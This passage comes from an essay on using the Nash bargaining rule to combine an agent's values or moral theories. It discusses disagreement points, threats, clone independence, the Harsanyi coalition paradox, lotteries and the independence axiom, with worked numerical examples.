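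With unequal credences, the candidate disagreement points lead to quite different recommendations. The table shows what Jane would do with 80% credence in total utilitarianism and 20% in anti-natalism. She allocates nothing to contraception in any row.

| Disagreement point | Its scores for total utilitarianism and anti-natalism | Exponents | Fertility treatment | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for each theory | −10, −10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 43% | 57% |
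| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 10% | 90% |
| Lottery between dictators | 6, −6 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 64% | 36% |
| Shares of the money | 6, −6 | equal | 56% | 44% |

The first row is the same whether we look for the worst outcomes among all the options or only on the frontier. The last two rows have the same fallback, because a lottery over the whole budget and a proportional split have the same expected scores when returns are linear. These two rows differ only in their exponents, so the gap between 64% and 56% comes from counting the credences twice.

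With ownership as the fallback, the allocation changes more steadily with credence than it does with the other fallbacks. Nets get all the money when Jane's credence in total utilitarianism is between about 45% and 55%. Above that range, the share for fertility treatment rises linearly, reaching 100% at full confidence. With inaction as the fallback, that share would never pass 23%.

The same steadiness is also bad for the less credible theory. In the last row, anti-natalism scores about −4.3, which is better than the −6 it would have without a contract, but worse than if Jane had burned the money. A fifth of the budget can be spent on what a theory values or used in trade, but it can't prevent the other four-fifths from being spent on things the theory considers wrong. Dividing the budget is therefore a poor fit for theories that consist mainly of prohibitions, which may have no particular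 use for their own share but forbid many uses of the rest.

Ownership also produces no compromise unless the representatives have something to trade. The one that favours deworming and the one that favours soup kitchens have nothing to trade, even if some third charity does fairly well on both views. Suppose each theory scores its own favourite at 10, the other's at 0 and the third charity at 4. With equal credences, the split gives each theory 5, so they keep it. They would agree on the third charity only if it scored more than 5.

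For an agent that is dividing money or time between positive aims, this still looks like the best candidate. The fallback is something the agent could actually do, options that all the components reject can't move it, and a component with 1% of the weight can't take the other 99% of the budget. Where some components mainly prohibit certain actions, inaction is the more natural starting point, though the agent has to accept the vetoes that come with it. The worst-outcome versions are the weakest candidates, because they make the rule's advice depend on how bad the rejected options are.

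### Guaranteed minimums and threats

Economists who study bargaining between people have their own candidates for the disagreement point, which assume that each party can act alone. Narahari's lecture notes *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (2012) list three. The first is a party's guaranteed minimum, the most it can be sure of getting when the other party does everything possible to hurt it. The second is the result of a focal equilibrium, the pattern of behaviour that circumstances make it natural to expect and in which neither party could do better by changing course alone. The third comes from rational threats.

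The guaranteed minimum is the most cautious of these, and a party that accepts it can't complain that the rule overestimated the alternative. Applying it to an agent's values is awkward, because we have to say what each value controls. If the components own shares of Jane's money, total utilitarianism can be sure of 6 and anti-natalism of −6, since each theory's favourite charity is the worst one for the other. The guaranteed minimum, the marketplace fallback and the focal equilibrium are then the same. If a component controls nothing, its guaranteed minimum is its worst available outcome, because the others can impose any outcome on it, and all the problems already described return. It is also hard to justify assuming that the components are hostile to each other when they are values like a person's love of music and their love of family.

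A more hostile approach lets the parties choose the fallback by making threats. Nash's 1950 paper took the disagreement point as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* extended the Nash rule to cases where each party can first announce what it will do if there is no deal. The two announcements determine the disagreement point, and the rule then selects the agreement. Nash derived this solution both from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

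Suppose an employer and a union are dividing 1 unit with equal weights and a fallback of (0, 0). The union then threatens a strike in which the employer would lose 0.5 and the union 0.1. The fallback becomes (−0.5, −0.1), so the employer's share drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the union gains 0.2 without striking. If the employer can threaten a lockout in which the union would lose 0.5 and the employer 0.1, and the losses add up, the fallback becomes (−0.6, −0.6) and the shares are equal again. If either side alone withdrew its threat, its share would fall to 0.3, but if the talks fail, both are much worse off than they would have been without threats.

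With equal weights, each party's share here depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks. A threat is therefore worth making whenever it would hurt the other party more than the party making it. One side's gain from the choice of threats is the other's loss, even though both gain from the deal. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a published Nobel seminar, Harsanyi notes that the best threats have the maximin and minimax properties familiar from games of pure conflict, which means that each party picks the threat that does best against the other's most damaging reply.

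All this depends on the players being able to commit to their threats. Once talks have failed, a strike lowers the union's payoff by 0.1 and achieves nothing, so the union would rather call it off, and an employer who knows this has no reason to give way. Harsanyi therefore describes cooperative games as ones where the players can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the negotiation as alternating offers with a risk of breakdown, with and without commitment. Their results differed from those of the standard models, and they could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions.

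An agent that combines its own values can decide whether to let threats count, and there is a good case for not letting them. Suppose Jane has equal credence in her two theories, and the anti-natalist representative can also fund a scheme that scores 9 for anti-natalism and −30 for total utilitarianism. Both theories rank contraception above this scheme, so a representative that spends its money on whatever its theory ranks highest will ignore the scheme, and all the money still goes to nets. But if representatives can make threats, the anti-natalist one should threaten to put its half of the budget into the scheme. The fallback then moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −0.5), and the Nash rule shifts a quarter of Jane's money from nets to contraception. Total utilitarianism ends up slightly below 0, so by its standard Jane might as well have kept her money. She would be funding contraception only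 to stop one of her own representatives from funding something that both theories consider worse.

### Overstated fallbacks

A party that can't make threats may still be able to exaggerate its fallback. In the division of 1 unit, the component that really has nothing without a deal gets 0.7 instead of 0.5 if it persuades the agent that its fallback is 0.4. By the formula for the first component's share, each unit of overstatement raises that share by 1 − w₁. A component with a weight of 0.2 therefore gains 0.8 of whatever it adds to its fallback, while one with a weight of 0.8 gains only 0.2. Components with the smallest weights gain the most from exaggerating because they would otherwise get so little of the surplus.

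If both components overstate their fallbacks, they can rule out any agreement. For example, if each claims a fallback of 0.6, no division of 1 unit satisfies both claims. If the agent then falls back on the real alternative, both get nothing.

Someone has to estimate how well each value would do without a deal, and a person who favors one value may exaggerate its figure. An honest mistake has the same effect. For example, someone who overrates how much their family enjoys the present arrangement will give family too strong a position in every bargain that uses the status quo as the disagreement point.

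Calculating the fallback from the list of options only changes which misstatements help. If each component's fallback is its worst available outcome, an advocate gains by playing down how bad that outcome is. Abdullah funds disease eradication if the rat experiments score −30 on the all-species view and cash transfers if they score −50. Someone who cared about all species and understood the rule would therefore tell him that the experiments weren't so bad. If the fallback is a lottery between dictators, an advocate does better by naming as the component's favourite an option that the other components rate very low, provided the agent never actually holds the lottery.

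## How the division into components changes the result

An advocate who can exaggerate a value's fallback can also list the value twice, or divide it into several values that each get a factor in the product. An honest agent has the same problem, because somebody has to list the components and, unlike the people at a negotiating table, a person's values can't be counted in any agreed way.

### Exact copies

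In the earlier example, 1 unit is divided between two components with a fallback of (0, 0). If the first gets x and the second gets 1 − x, the symmetric Nash rule maximizes x(1 − x) and splits the unit equally. If the second component is listed twice, both entries have utility 1 − x, so the product becomes x(1 − x)², which is largest when x is 1/3. The first component's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent cares about the same things as before. With nine entries for the second component, the first would get 1/10.

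The weighted rule avoids this if the copies split the original weight. Two entries with weights of 1/4 together contribute (1 − x)^(1/4) × (1 − x)^(1/4) = (1 − x)^(1/2) to the product, the same as a single entry with a weight of 1/2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property *clone independence*. The rule of following the moral theory with the highest credence lacks this property. If someone has 40% credence in a theory that forbids eating meat and 60% in one that permits it, the rule permits eating meat. If the person then distinguishes two versions of the permissive theory and has 30% credence in each, the rule forbids it.

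Kalai proved that for two parties, the weighted Nash rules are exactly the rules we get by applying the symmetric rule to copies of the parties. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same outcome as two copies of the first party and one of the second, because g₁ × g₁ × g₂ is the cube of g₁^(2/3) × g₂^(1/3). The same algebra works for longer lists, so weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 amount to five, three and two copies. (Copies can produce only fractional weights, but with enough of them we can get as close as we like to any other weight.)

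Dividing value into components is therefore also a way of weighting it. An agent that weights all its values equally to avoid judging their importance still makes that judgement when it writes the list. Someone who lists health, family, jazz and opera as equally weighted components gives music half of the total weight.

The problem partly returns in the marketplace model of Kaczmarek and colleagues, where credences determine how much money each theory's representative owns and the symmetric Nash rule divides the gains from trade. When Jane had 80% credence in total utilitarianism and 20% in anti-natalism, 56% of her money went to fertility treatment and the rest to malaria nets. If she now distinguishes two nearly identical versions of total utilitarianism, with 40% credence in each, the share for fertility treatment rises to 60%. The fallback is the same, because both versions would spend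 their money on fertility treatment, but the utilitarian gain now appears twice in the product. If she divides anti-natalism in two instead, the share drops to 52%. The effect is modest because the fallback already reflects her credences. A proportional split without contracts would eliminate it.

Switching to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives every party the same fraction of its maximum gain, only partly solves the problem. When the second component appears twice with the utility 1 − x, the rule still picks x = 1/2, which gives all three entries half of their maximum. But *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) argues that this idea of a copy is too narrow, because a party that divides its interests between two agents might also divide its winnings between them however it likes. Each of the three agents could then get the whole unit, so the rule gives each of them a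 third, and the party that split gets two-thirds.

### Splitting a component into different concerns

In practice, an agent usually has to decide whether to group concerns that are related rather than identical. Suppose a budget of 1 is divided between family and music, each with a weight of 1/2. Family's utility is the amount spent on it. Music's utility is 2x + y, where x is the amount spent on concerts and y the amount spent on records. Under the Nash rule, music gets half of the budget, all of which goes to concerts because a pound spent on records adds half as much utility.

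If concerts and records are instead separate components with weights of 1/4, each gets a quarter of the budget, and family still gets half. Measured by the original 2x + y, music's utility falls from 1 to 0.75.

Whether that is a loss depends on the list. With two components, the second plan is wasteful, because moving the money for records to concerts would help music and cost family nothing. With three components it is on the Pareto frontier, because the same move would hurt records. The floor guarantee depends on the list in the same way. As a component, records are sure of a quarter of their largest possible gain, but inside music they are sure of nothing. So the rule protects whatever the agent has named as a component and leaves the concerns inside it to a weighted sum. (Records are still better off there than if the agent had left them out altogether, since they would get money if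 concerts became expensive enough.)

The split also removes the effect of the 2 in 2x + y. Once concerts are a separate component, doubling their utility only changes its units, which doesn't affect the result because the rule is scale invariant. An agent that still thinks concerts matter twice as much as records has to put this into the weights. Weights of 1/3 and 1/6 would give concerts a third of the budget and records a sixth.

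The two new components contribute x^(1/4) × y^(1/4) to the product, which equals (√(xy))^(1/2). For outcomes without chance, splitting the music component is therefore equivalent to keeping a single component with a weight of 1/2 and changing its utility function from 2x + y to √(xy). With 2x + y, enough concerts make up for having no records, but with √(xy), no number of concerts does. An agent that is unsure whether to split a component can ask which of these functions is closer to what it cares about.

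The equivalence fails for lotteries. If a coin toss decides whether all the music money goes to concerts or all of it to records, each separate component has an expected value of half its maximum, but the single component that requires both has a value of zero whichever way the coin lands.

### Video games in five worlds

Splitting a component can also affect the other components, even when the total weight stays the same. Garrabrant's agent, with its weights of 2/3 for saving the world and 1/3 for video games, provides an example. There are five equally likely kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour's effort in world 5 is five times as likely to save it as an hour in world 1. The agent plans in advance what share of its time it will spend on world-saving in each. If p₁ to p₅ are these shares, the world-saving component has the utility

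S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

With a single gaming component, whose utility is the total time left for games in all five worlds, the Nash rule maximizes S² × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅). The best plan is to spend all the time in worlds 1 and 2 on games and all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 on saving the world. On average, the agent spends 60% of its time on world-saving.

Garrabrant objects that this plan treats games in one world as a substitute for games in another. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about every possible world, but someone who wants to play a video game wants to play it in the world they are in. According to Garrabrant, even before learning which world that is, the gaming side would choose the same amount of gaming in every world over a larger total concentrated in a few. Garrabrant therefore splits the gaming component, which has a weight of 1/3,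 into five components with weights of 1/15, one for each world.

The rule now maximizes the product of ten copies of S and the five gaming factors, 1 − p₁ to 1 − p₅. Multiplying the gaming factors by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 doesn't change which plan is best. The fifteen factors then add up to 150 whatever the agent does, because an extra hour of world-saving adds as much to the ten copies of S as it takes from that world's gaming factor. Their average is therefore always 10, so their geometric mean can't exceed 10. It equals 10 only when every factor is 10, which happens when the share of time for world-saving in world i is (i − 1)/i.

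| Components | World-saving time in worlds 1 to 5 | Average time | S, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for world-saving, one for games | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 12 |
| One for world-saving, five for games | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 54% | 10 |
| Five for world-saving, five for games | 2/3 in every world | 67% | 10 |

The split lowers the average time for world-saving from 60% to about 54% and reduces that component's utility by a sixth. It also spreads games over all five worlds. World 1 gets no world-saving effort, but Garrabrant doesn't regard this as neglect, because the world-saving component benefits from the extra effort in the other worlds. The same would not be true of a world without games, because the love of games there gains nothing from games elsewhere.

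The last row, which Garrabrant doesn't consider, also splits world-saving into five components, each with a weight of 2/15. It achieves no more world-saving than the row above but leaves much less time for games, because each new component gets a share of the time even where effort does little good. This is a reason not to split a value whose parts are interchangeable.

All these splits divide the original weight. If the agent instead gave each of the five gaming components the full original weight, half that of world-saving, the average time for world-saving would drop to about 22%. Most of the drop would come from counting the same liking for games five times, which would reduce world-saving's share of the total weight to 2/7.

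### Merging components

Economists call the opposite problem the *joint-bargaining paradox*, or the Harsanyi paradox, after John Harsanyi, who described it in 1977. Three equal parties who divide 1 unit get a third each. If two of them bargain as one, there are only two parties, and each gets half. The merged pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the outsider's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gets anything unless everyone agrees, but can in other settings. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, raise each member's gain to the power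 of 1 divided by the size of its coalition, so every coalition has the same total weight whatever its size. In the example, the two coalition members each have an exponent of 1/2 and a share of 1/4, and the player on its own has an exponent of 1 and a share of 1/2.

One derivation adds to the familiar conditions a requirement that coalitions get equal totals, whatever their size, when they divide a fixed amount. The ordinary Nash rule meets every condition except this one, so the paradox comes from the decision to count coalitions instead of members.

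The same thing can happen when an agent reorganizes its list of components. Suppose family, work and music have equal weights, and the agent then groups family and work under "duties" and puts music under "pleasures". If the two headings get equal weight, music's share of a divisible budget rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

According to Vidal-Puga, Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by saying that a merger reduces several "rights to talk" to one. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) models a right to talk as the right to propose a deal. The chance that a coalition's proposal comes up for a vote is proportional to its size, so members keep their rights when they join. In an example with three traders, two of whom can achieve something without the third, bargaining as a unit lowers the payoff of each of the two from about 1.135 to 1.125,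 but raises it to 1.167 when they keep their rights to talk. In the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) proves that the paradox disappears in all convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it.

Other rules lie between counting groups and counting members. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules from a set of axioms. In each rule, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed exponent of 0 or more. With an exponent of 0, the merged pair in Harsanyi's example gets half of the unit. With 1/2 it gets about 59%, and with 1 it gets two-thirds. The axioms don't determine the exponent, so an agent that accepts them all still has to decide how much a component's weight should depend on the number of concerns inside it.

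The result depends on the merged component's utility function as well as its weight. In Imai's example in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, three people divide 1 unit of money. The first person's utility is the amount received, and the other two have square-root utilities. The symmetric Nash rule gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the two with square-root utilities bargain as one person and divide the proceeds equally, they get 1/3 between them instead of 1/2.

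Imai objects that real coalitions needn't act as one person, since the members could always agree to go on bargaining separately. They can even do better than before by signing a contract that makes one member's utility rise in proportion to the pair's total. That member then bargains like someone who doesn't mind risk, and the pair's combined share rises to 2/3. No such contract exists between an agent's values, but the agent chooses the utility function of any component it creates by merging others. If it kept the pair's combined weight of 2/3 but made the merged component's utility linear in money, that component would also get 2/3 of the budget, whereas the separate components together got 1/2.

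Merging components does not change the result for outcomes without chance if the new component keeps its members' combined weight and its utility is the weighted geometric mean of their gains. For two members with weights of 1/3 each and gains of b and c, this gives (b^(1/2) × c^(1/2))^(2/3), which equals b^(1/3) × c^(1/3). Grouping matters when the combined weight changes, or when the agent multiplies between components but adds within them.

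### Where to draw the boundaries

Keeping the total weight fixed deals with exact copies and with Harsanyi's paradox, but the agent still needs a principle for deciding which concerns to add together and which to keep separate.

For moral theories, credence is an obvious candidate for defining the components. Each theory in which the agent has some credence is a component, weighted by that credence. If a theory has several versions, its credence divides among them, which sets their weights. But an agent can have credence in a broad family of theories as well as in one precise version, and credence alone doesn't determine which of the two is the component.

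The result also depends on which uncertainties count as moral, because each theory takes an ordinary expectation over the rest. Heiyau has 1% credence that insects can suffer. If she treats this as a disagreement between two moral theories, the Nash rule gives insects 1% of her budget. But whether insects can suffer looks at least partly like a question of fact. Suppose instead that she has a single theory on which all suffering counts, and that a pound spent on insects would do a billion times as much good as a pound spent on people if insects can suffer. The expected value of spending on insects is then ten million times as high, so she would spend her whole budget on them, even though her credence is still 1%. There is also no credence to use for a person's love of family or music, because these aren't beliefs that might be true or false.

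For values like these, an agent could use psychological separateness as the test, counting two concerns as distinct components if they feel like distinct desires. This fits the way people talk about being torn between parts of themselves. But the number of desires someone can tell apart depends on how closely they look. A musician may notice separate desires for jazz, opera and chamber music where someone else notices only a desire for music, and the symmetric rule would then give music three times the weight for the musician. Even if the total weight on music is fixed, the musician would have to support all three kinds, while the other person could support only the kind that takes the fewest resources.

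Another idea is to let a concern stand alone whenever it would do better. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, model groups whose members can stay or leave and bargain alone. They prove that if members keep switching whenever they would gain, eventually nobody wants to switch. But this test is far too permissive for an agent's values. If dividing 1 unit requires every party's agreement and each group counts once, a member of a pair facing one outsider gets 1/4 by staying and 1/3 by leaving. Leaving is also better for a member of any larger group, as long as there is at least one other group, so every concern would leave. If each concern could then divide into smaller ones, there would be no natural place to stop.

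Garrabrant's argument about games suggests that a better test is whether the person would accept trades between two concerns. Records and concerts belong in one component if the person would give up all their records for enough concerts, and in separate components if no number of concerts would be enough. With this test, unlike the others, the agent can tell where to stop splitting. The gamer who won't trade games in this world for games in another would probably give up Monday's game for a longer one on Saturday, so the days of the week don't need separate components.

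The test also has the advantage of directly checking what the choice between adding and multiplying affects. But it doesn't provide the weights of the separated parts. A person's refusal to trade away records doesn't show whether music's weight of 1/2 should be divided into 1/4 and 1/4 or into 1/3 and 1/6. The test also rewards stubbornness, since refusing to trade records away raises their share of the budget from nothing to a quarter.

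Many people might give up most of their records for concerts, but not the last few. Separate components for concerts and records would be too rigid for them, and a single component with the utility 2x + y could lead them to give up every record. The agent could keep a single music component but give it the utility 2√x + √y, so that it always spends some money on both. But because this function has diminishing returns and family's does not, music's share of the budget falls from 1/2 to 1/3, with four-fifths of that share going to concerts. Squaring the function restores music's share to 1/2 and keeps the four-to-one split between concerts and records. The two functions rank every combination of concerts and records in the same order, and differ only in how they rank lotteries. So the agent has to know how much risk it would take with its music before it can work out how much to spend on it.

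## Lotteries, single decisions and whole plans

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum never has a reason to toss a coin. If a concert scores 0.6 and a family dinner 0.4, any lottery between them scores somewhere in between, so the agent can just go to the concert. The Nash rule can rank a lottery above every option in it. With equal weights, the concert has gains of (1, 0) and the dinner (0, 1), so each has a product of 0, while a coin toss between them has expected gains of (0.5, 0.5) and a product of 0.25. The same can happen when no gain is zero. Options with gains of (4, 1) and (1, 4) both have a product of 4, and a coin toss between them has a product of 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25.

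This happens because the rule averages over the lottery before it multiplies, which turns two lopsided outcomes into an even pair of expectations.

Such preferences violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, which is unrelated to Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two lotteries give C with the same probability, and otherwise one gives A and the other gives B. The axiom requires an agent to rank the lotteries the way it ranks A and B, because C is the same in both. The Nash rule ranks the concert and the dinner equally. If C is the dinner, the axiom therefore requires a coin toss between the concert and the dinner to be as good as a certain dinner, but the rule ranks the toss higher.

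Some people think the independence axiom conflicts with fairness. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) discusses Peter Diamond's example of a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens. If it doesn't matter which citizen gets the good, the axiom implies that giving it to the first is just as good as tossing a coin for it. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both a chance.

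Epstein and Segal replace independence with a preference for randomizing and a symmetry condition. The symmetry condition requires, for example, that if two lotteries are equally good, a mixture with a third of the first and two-thirds of the second is as good as one with two-thirds of the first and a third of the second. They prove that the group's ranking is then a quadratic function of its members' utilities. The product of two utilities is quadratic, so the symmetric Nash rule for two components qualifies, but the argument doesn't extend to three. Gains of (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4, but mixing three parts of the first with one of the second gives a product of about 5.1, while the reverse mixture gives about 5.4. Also, a citizen has a claim to a fair chance, but it is less obvious that a component of value such as a love of music does.

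### Alice and Bob choose a city

Garrabrant's example against the axiom is a married couple treated as one agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston. Bob then hears of a job in California that he would like far more than either city, and the couple think he has an 80% chance of getting it. They have to decide where to go if he doesn't get the job.

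Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the ones in the first three rows of this table fit the story. The weights are equal and the fallback is zero for both.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| California | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 2.42 | 0.87 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.52 |

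In a straight choice between the two cities, Boston has the higher Nash product, 0.2 to 0.1. Once California is likely, Atlanta is the better fallback, by 0.87 to 0.52. Switching from Boston to Atlanta then lowers Bob's expected gain by only 7%, compared with 90% in the straight choice, because he will probably be in California anyway. It raises Alice's expected gain by 80%. With these numbers, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of the job is above about 4%.

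The table assumes that the couple don't toss coins of their own. If they did, they would choose between the two cities at random, with a 43% chance of Atlanta. With the job in prospect, they would make Atlanta the certain fallback, so they would still violate the axiom. They would also turn California down about a quarter of the time it was offered, to increase Alice's expected time in Atlanta. I find that much harder to accept than the original story.

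One way to keep the axiom is to describe the outcomes more finely. Atlanta after missing out on California could count as a different outcome from plain Atlanta, with a higher utility for the couple. But the description would also have to include how likely the job had been, because at a 3% chance they would choose Boston. If utility can depend on the odds of things that didn't happen, the theory still formally holds but rules out few patterns of choice.

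### The money pump

The standard argument for independence is that people who violate it can be led to pay for nothing. Suppose the couple settle on Atlanta as the fallback and the job falls through. If they apply the rule afresh, Boston beats Atlanta, so they would pay a small fee to switch. They end up with California if the job comes through and Boston minus the fee if it doesn't, but they could have chosen Boston as the fallback at the start and paid no fee.

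Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't pay, because they don't want to switch. They chose a policy after considering all the possibilities, and Bob accepted a worse result if the job fell through in exchange for California if it came through. Even if they had never discussed the other cities until the job fell through, they could ask which policy they would have chosen beforehand and follow it.

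Epstein and Segal show how to build this behaviour into the formula. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2 and two units add 3. The best plan under the product rule is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. But if the rule is applied again after the first person wins the toss, an equal split of the money gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the rule no longer selects the original plan.

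To prevent this, the rule has to add to each person's utility what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. The equal split then scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the alternative scores 12 × 15 = 180, so the rule keeps the plan.

The same correction answers the objection that the agent would toss coins endlessly. If a toss sends the agent to the family dinner and the agent then reconsiders its options from scratch, it has the same two options and the same reason to toss again. With the correction, the agent counts music's chance in the first toss, so a second toss would lower the product.

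An agent that keeps to its policies therefore can't be pumped in this way. But it has to give weight to events it knows didn't happen. Bob may think he owes this to Alice because they had an agreement. Within one person, nobody was promised anything, so the agent needs some other reason to give up an option that is better by its own rule today.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The case for weighted sums rests on the same axiom. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, spell out the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. The group and all its members must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group must respect a Pareto principle with two parts. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some prefer the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. It follows that the group's utility function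 is

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the a's are positive numbers. With only the first part of the Pareto principle, some of them could be zero or negative.

If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then W can depend only on the members' utilities. When two lotteries are mixed half and half, each member's utility for the mixture is the average of that member's utilities for the two lotteries, and W must also be the average of its two values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages in this way. The product of the utilities doesn't, as the example of the concert and the dinner shows.

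The Nash rule respects the Pareto principle where everyone can gain, and its components have ordinary utility functions. It avoids the theorem's conclusion because the agent as a whole violates independence. I don't think the theorem is a separate objection, but it does show what a strict preference for sharing requires. In the linear budget with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every weighted sum either gives some component nothing or is indifferent between that and sharing. An agent that strictly prefers sharing there has to violate independence or ignore the components' unanimous preferences.

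Mongin and Pivato also review a long-running criticism by the economist Amartya Sen. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how someone chooses between gambles, but the axioms don't imply that they measure how well off the person is. Sen therefore doubted that Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism, which adds up welfare. This criticism matters for ethics, but it is little reason to prefer the Nash rule, which uses the same utilities.

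The theorem also fails when individuals assign their own probabilities to events, as Mongin proved in 1995. If two people have different utility functions but agree about at least one pair of options, the group can meet all the conditions only if their probabilities are identical. Roughly, the weighted sum has a separate term for each person in each state of the world, and those terms don't combine into one set of probabilities and one utility function unless the two people share either their probabilities or their utility function. This limitation is serious for a society. It matters less within one agent, who normally uses the same probabilities when valuing family and music, though it could matter for someone torn between worldviews that differ on facts as well as values.

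In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that any choice rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and a linearity condition must maximize a weighted sum. Linearity here means that the expected utilities are the same whether the group applies the rule before or after it learns which decision it faces. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two people, the rules that meet both conditions are exactly the weighted sums that break ties in an egalitarian way. Only a weighted sum can therefore avoid the conflict between Alice and Bob's plans before and after the news in every case, so replacing the Nash product with another kind of formula would not solve the problem.

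### Sequences that are worse for everyone

Even without a trader to run a money pump, applying the rule afresh at each step can lower every component's expected gain. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves this for ex-ante prioritarianism, a view in ethics on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Options are ranked by taking each person's expected well-being, applying a function that rises ever more slowly, and adding up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the ranking is the same as that of a symmetric Nash product with a fallback of zero.

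In Gustafsson's case, an agent chooses after a fair coin toss. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent can give Alice and Bob 1 each. After heads, it can instead give Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5, and after tails it can give Alice 0.5 and Bob 1.7. (The numbers are mine, since Gustafsson's proof works for any function of this kind.) The product is 0.85 for the unequal option and 1 for the equal one, so the equal option is best under the rule whether the coin lands heads or tails.

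| Plan | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal option both times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unequal option after heads only | 1.35 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Unequal option after tails only | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Unequal option both times | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |

Before the coin lands, both people expect 1.1 from always taking the unequal option and only 1 from the plan the rule leads to. So the objection applies to the Nash rule too. Epstein and Segal's example has the same structure, because giving all the money to the loser of the toss lowers both expectations from 7 to 6.5.

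Lotteries reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. If the agent can randomize after the coin lands, under the Nash rule it takes the unequal option with a probability of about 0.29. Each person then expects about 1.03, still less than 1.1.

A *resolute* agent avoids the problem by choosing the best plan from some starting point and sticking to it, as Alice and Bob do. Gustafsson objects that the starting point is arbitrary, because we could always begin the story earlier. Starting from the first choice an agent ever faces doesn't help if Alice makes the choice after heads and Bob makes the one after tails. Each would then start after the coin had landed, and together they would carry out the worse plan.

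This last objection has less force for a single agent, because the same person chooses after heads and after tails and can plan before the toss. Gustafsson also considers planning from the beginning of time, but some people might never have existed, and they may have had no expected well-being then. A similar problem arises within one person. Someone who discovers opera at forty has a component that didn't exist when they made their first plans, and it isn't clear what its expected gain from those plans should have been.

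Gustafsson also argues that resoluteness defeats the purpose of giving priority to the worse off. After heads, the resolute agent gives Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5, although it could give them 1 each and knows that the coin won't be tossed again. This objection is the more worrying one for a component with a small weight. The plan may have been good for that component on average, but the agent can end up knowingly neglecting it because of what would have happened if chance had gone the other way.

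### What a lottery protects

When the agent uses a lottery, the floor is guaranteed only on average. If a component with a weight of 0.2 has a one-in-five chance of winning a single indivisible decision, it has a four-in-five chance of getting nothing.

Repetition strengthens the guarantee. Over ten separate decisions of equal importance, the chance that the component never wins is about 11%, and over fifty it is about one in 70,000. Over a hundred, the component will usually win between 12 and 28 times. The guarantee is therefore fairly reliable for a person choosing what to do each evening, but weak for a single choice that decides most of what will ever matter.

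Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this point with the case of James, who has a philanthropic budget and can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in his position want to divide the money. If returns are linear and the fallback is each theory's worst outcome, the Nash rule recommends splitting the budget in proportion to his credences. But if his credences are 60% for poverty and 40% for animals, the rule rates a lottery that gives poverty a 60% chance of the whole budget and animals a 40% chance as equally good, because each theory's expected gain is the same as under the split.

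Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to let a coin toss decide where all of it goes. They conclude that the rule doesn't capture the reason for splitting. Either returns diminish after all, in which case expected choiceworthiness can also recommend a split, or splitting isn't better.

They consider the defence that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, the law of large numbers would produce a split across all their donations. But this solves a coordination problem between donors, and James wanted to know what to do about his own uncertainty.

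Breaking ties in favour of certainty would select the split when it and the coin are exactly tied, but not if splitting had even a small cost. If administering the split uses up 1% of the budget, both theories' gains from it fall by 1% and the Nash rule ranks the coin strictly higher. An agent that cares about actual sharing would surely pay the 1%.

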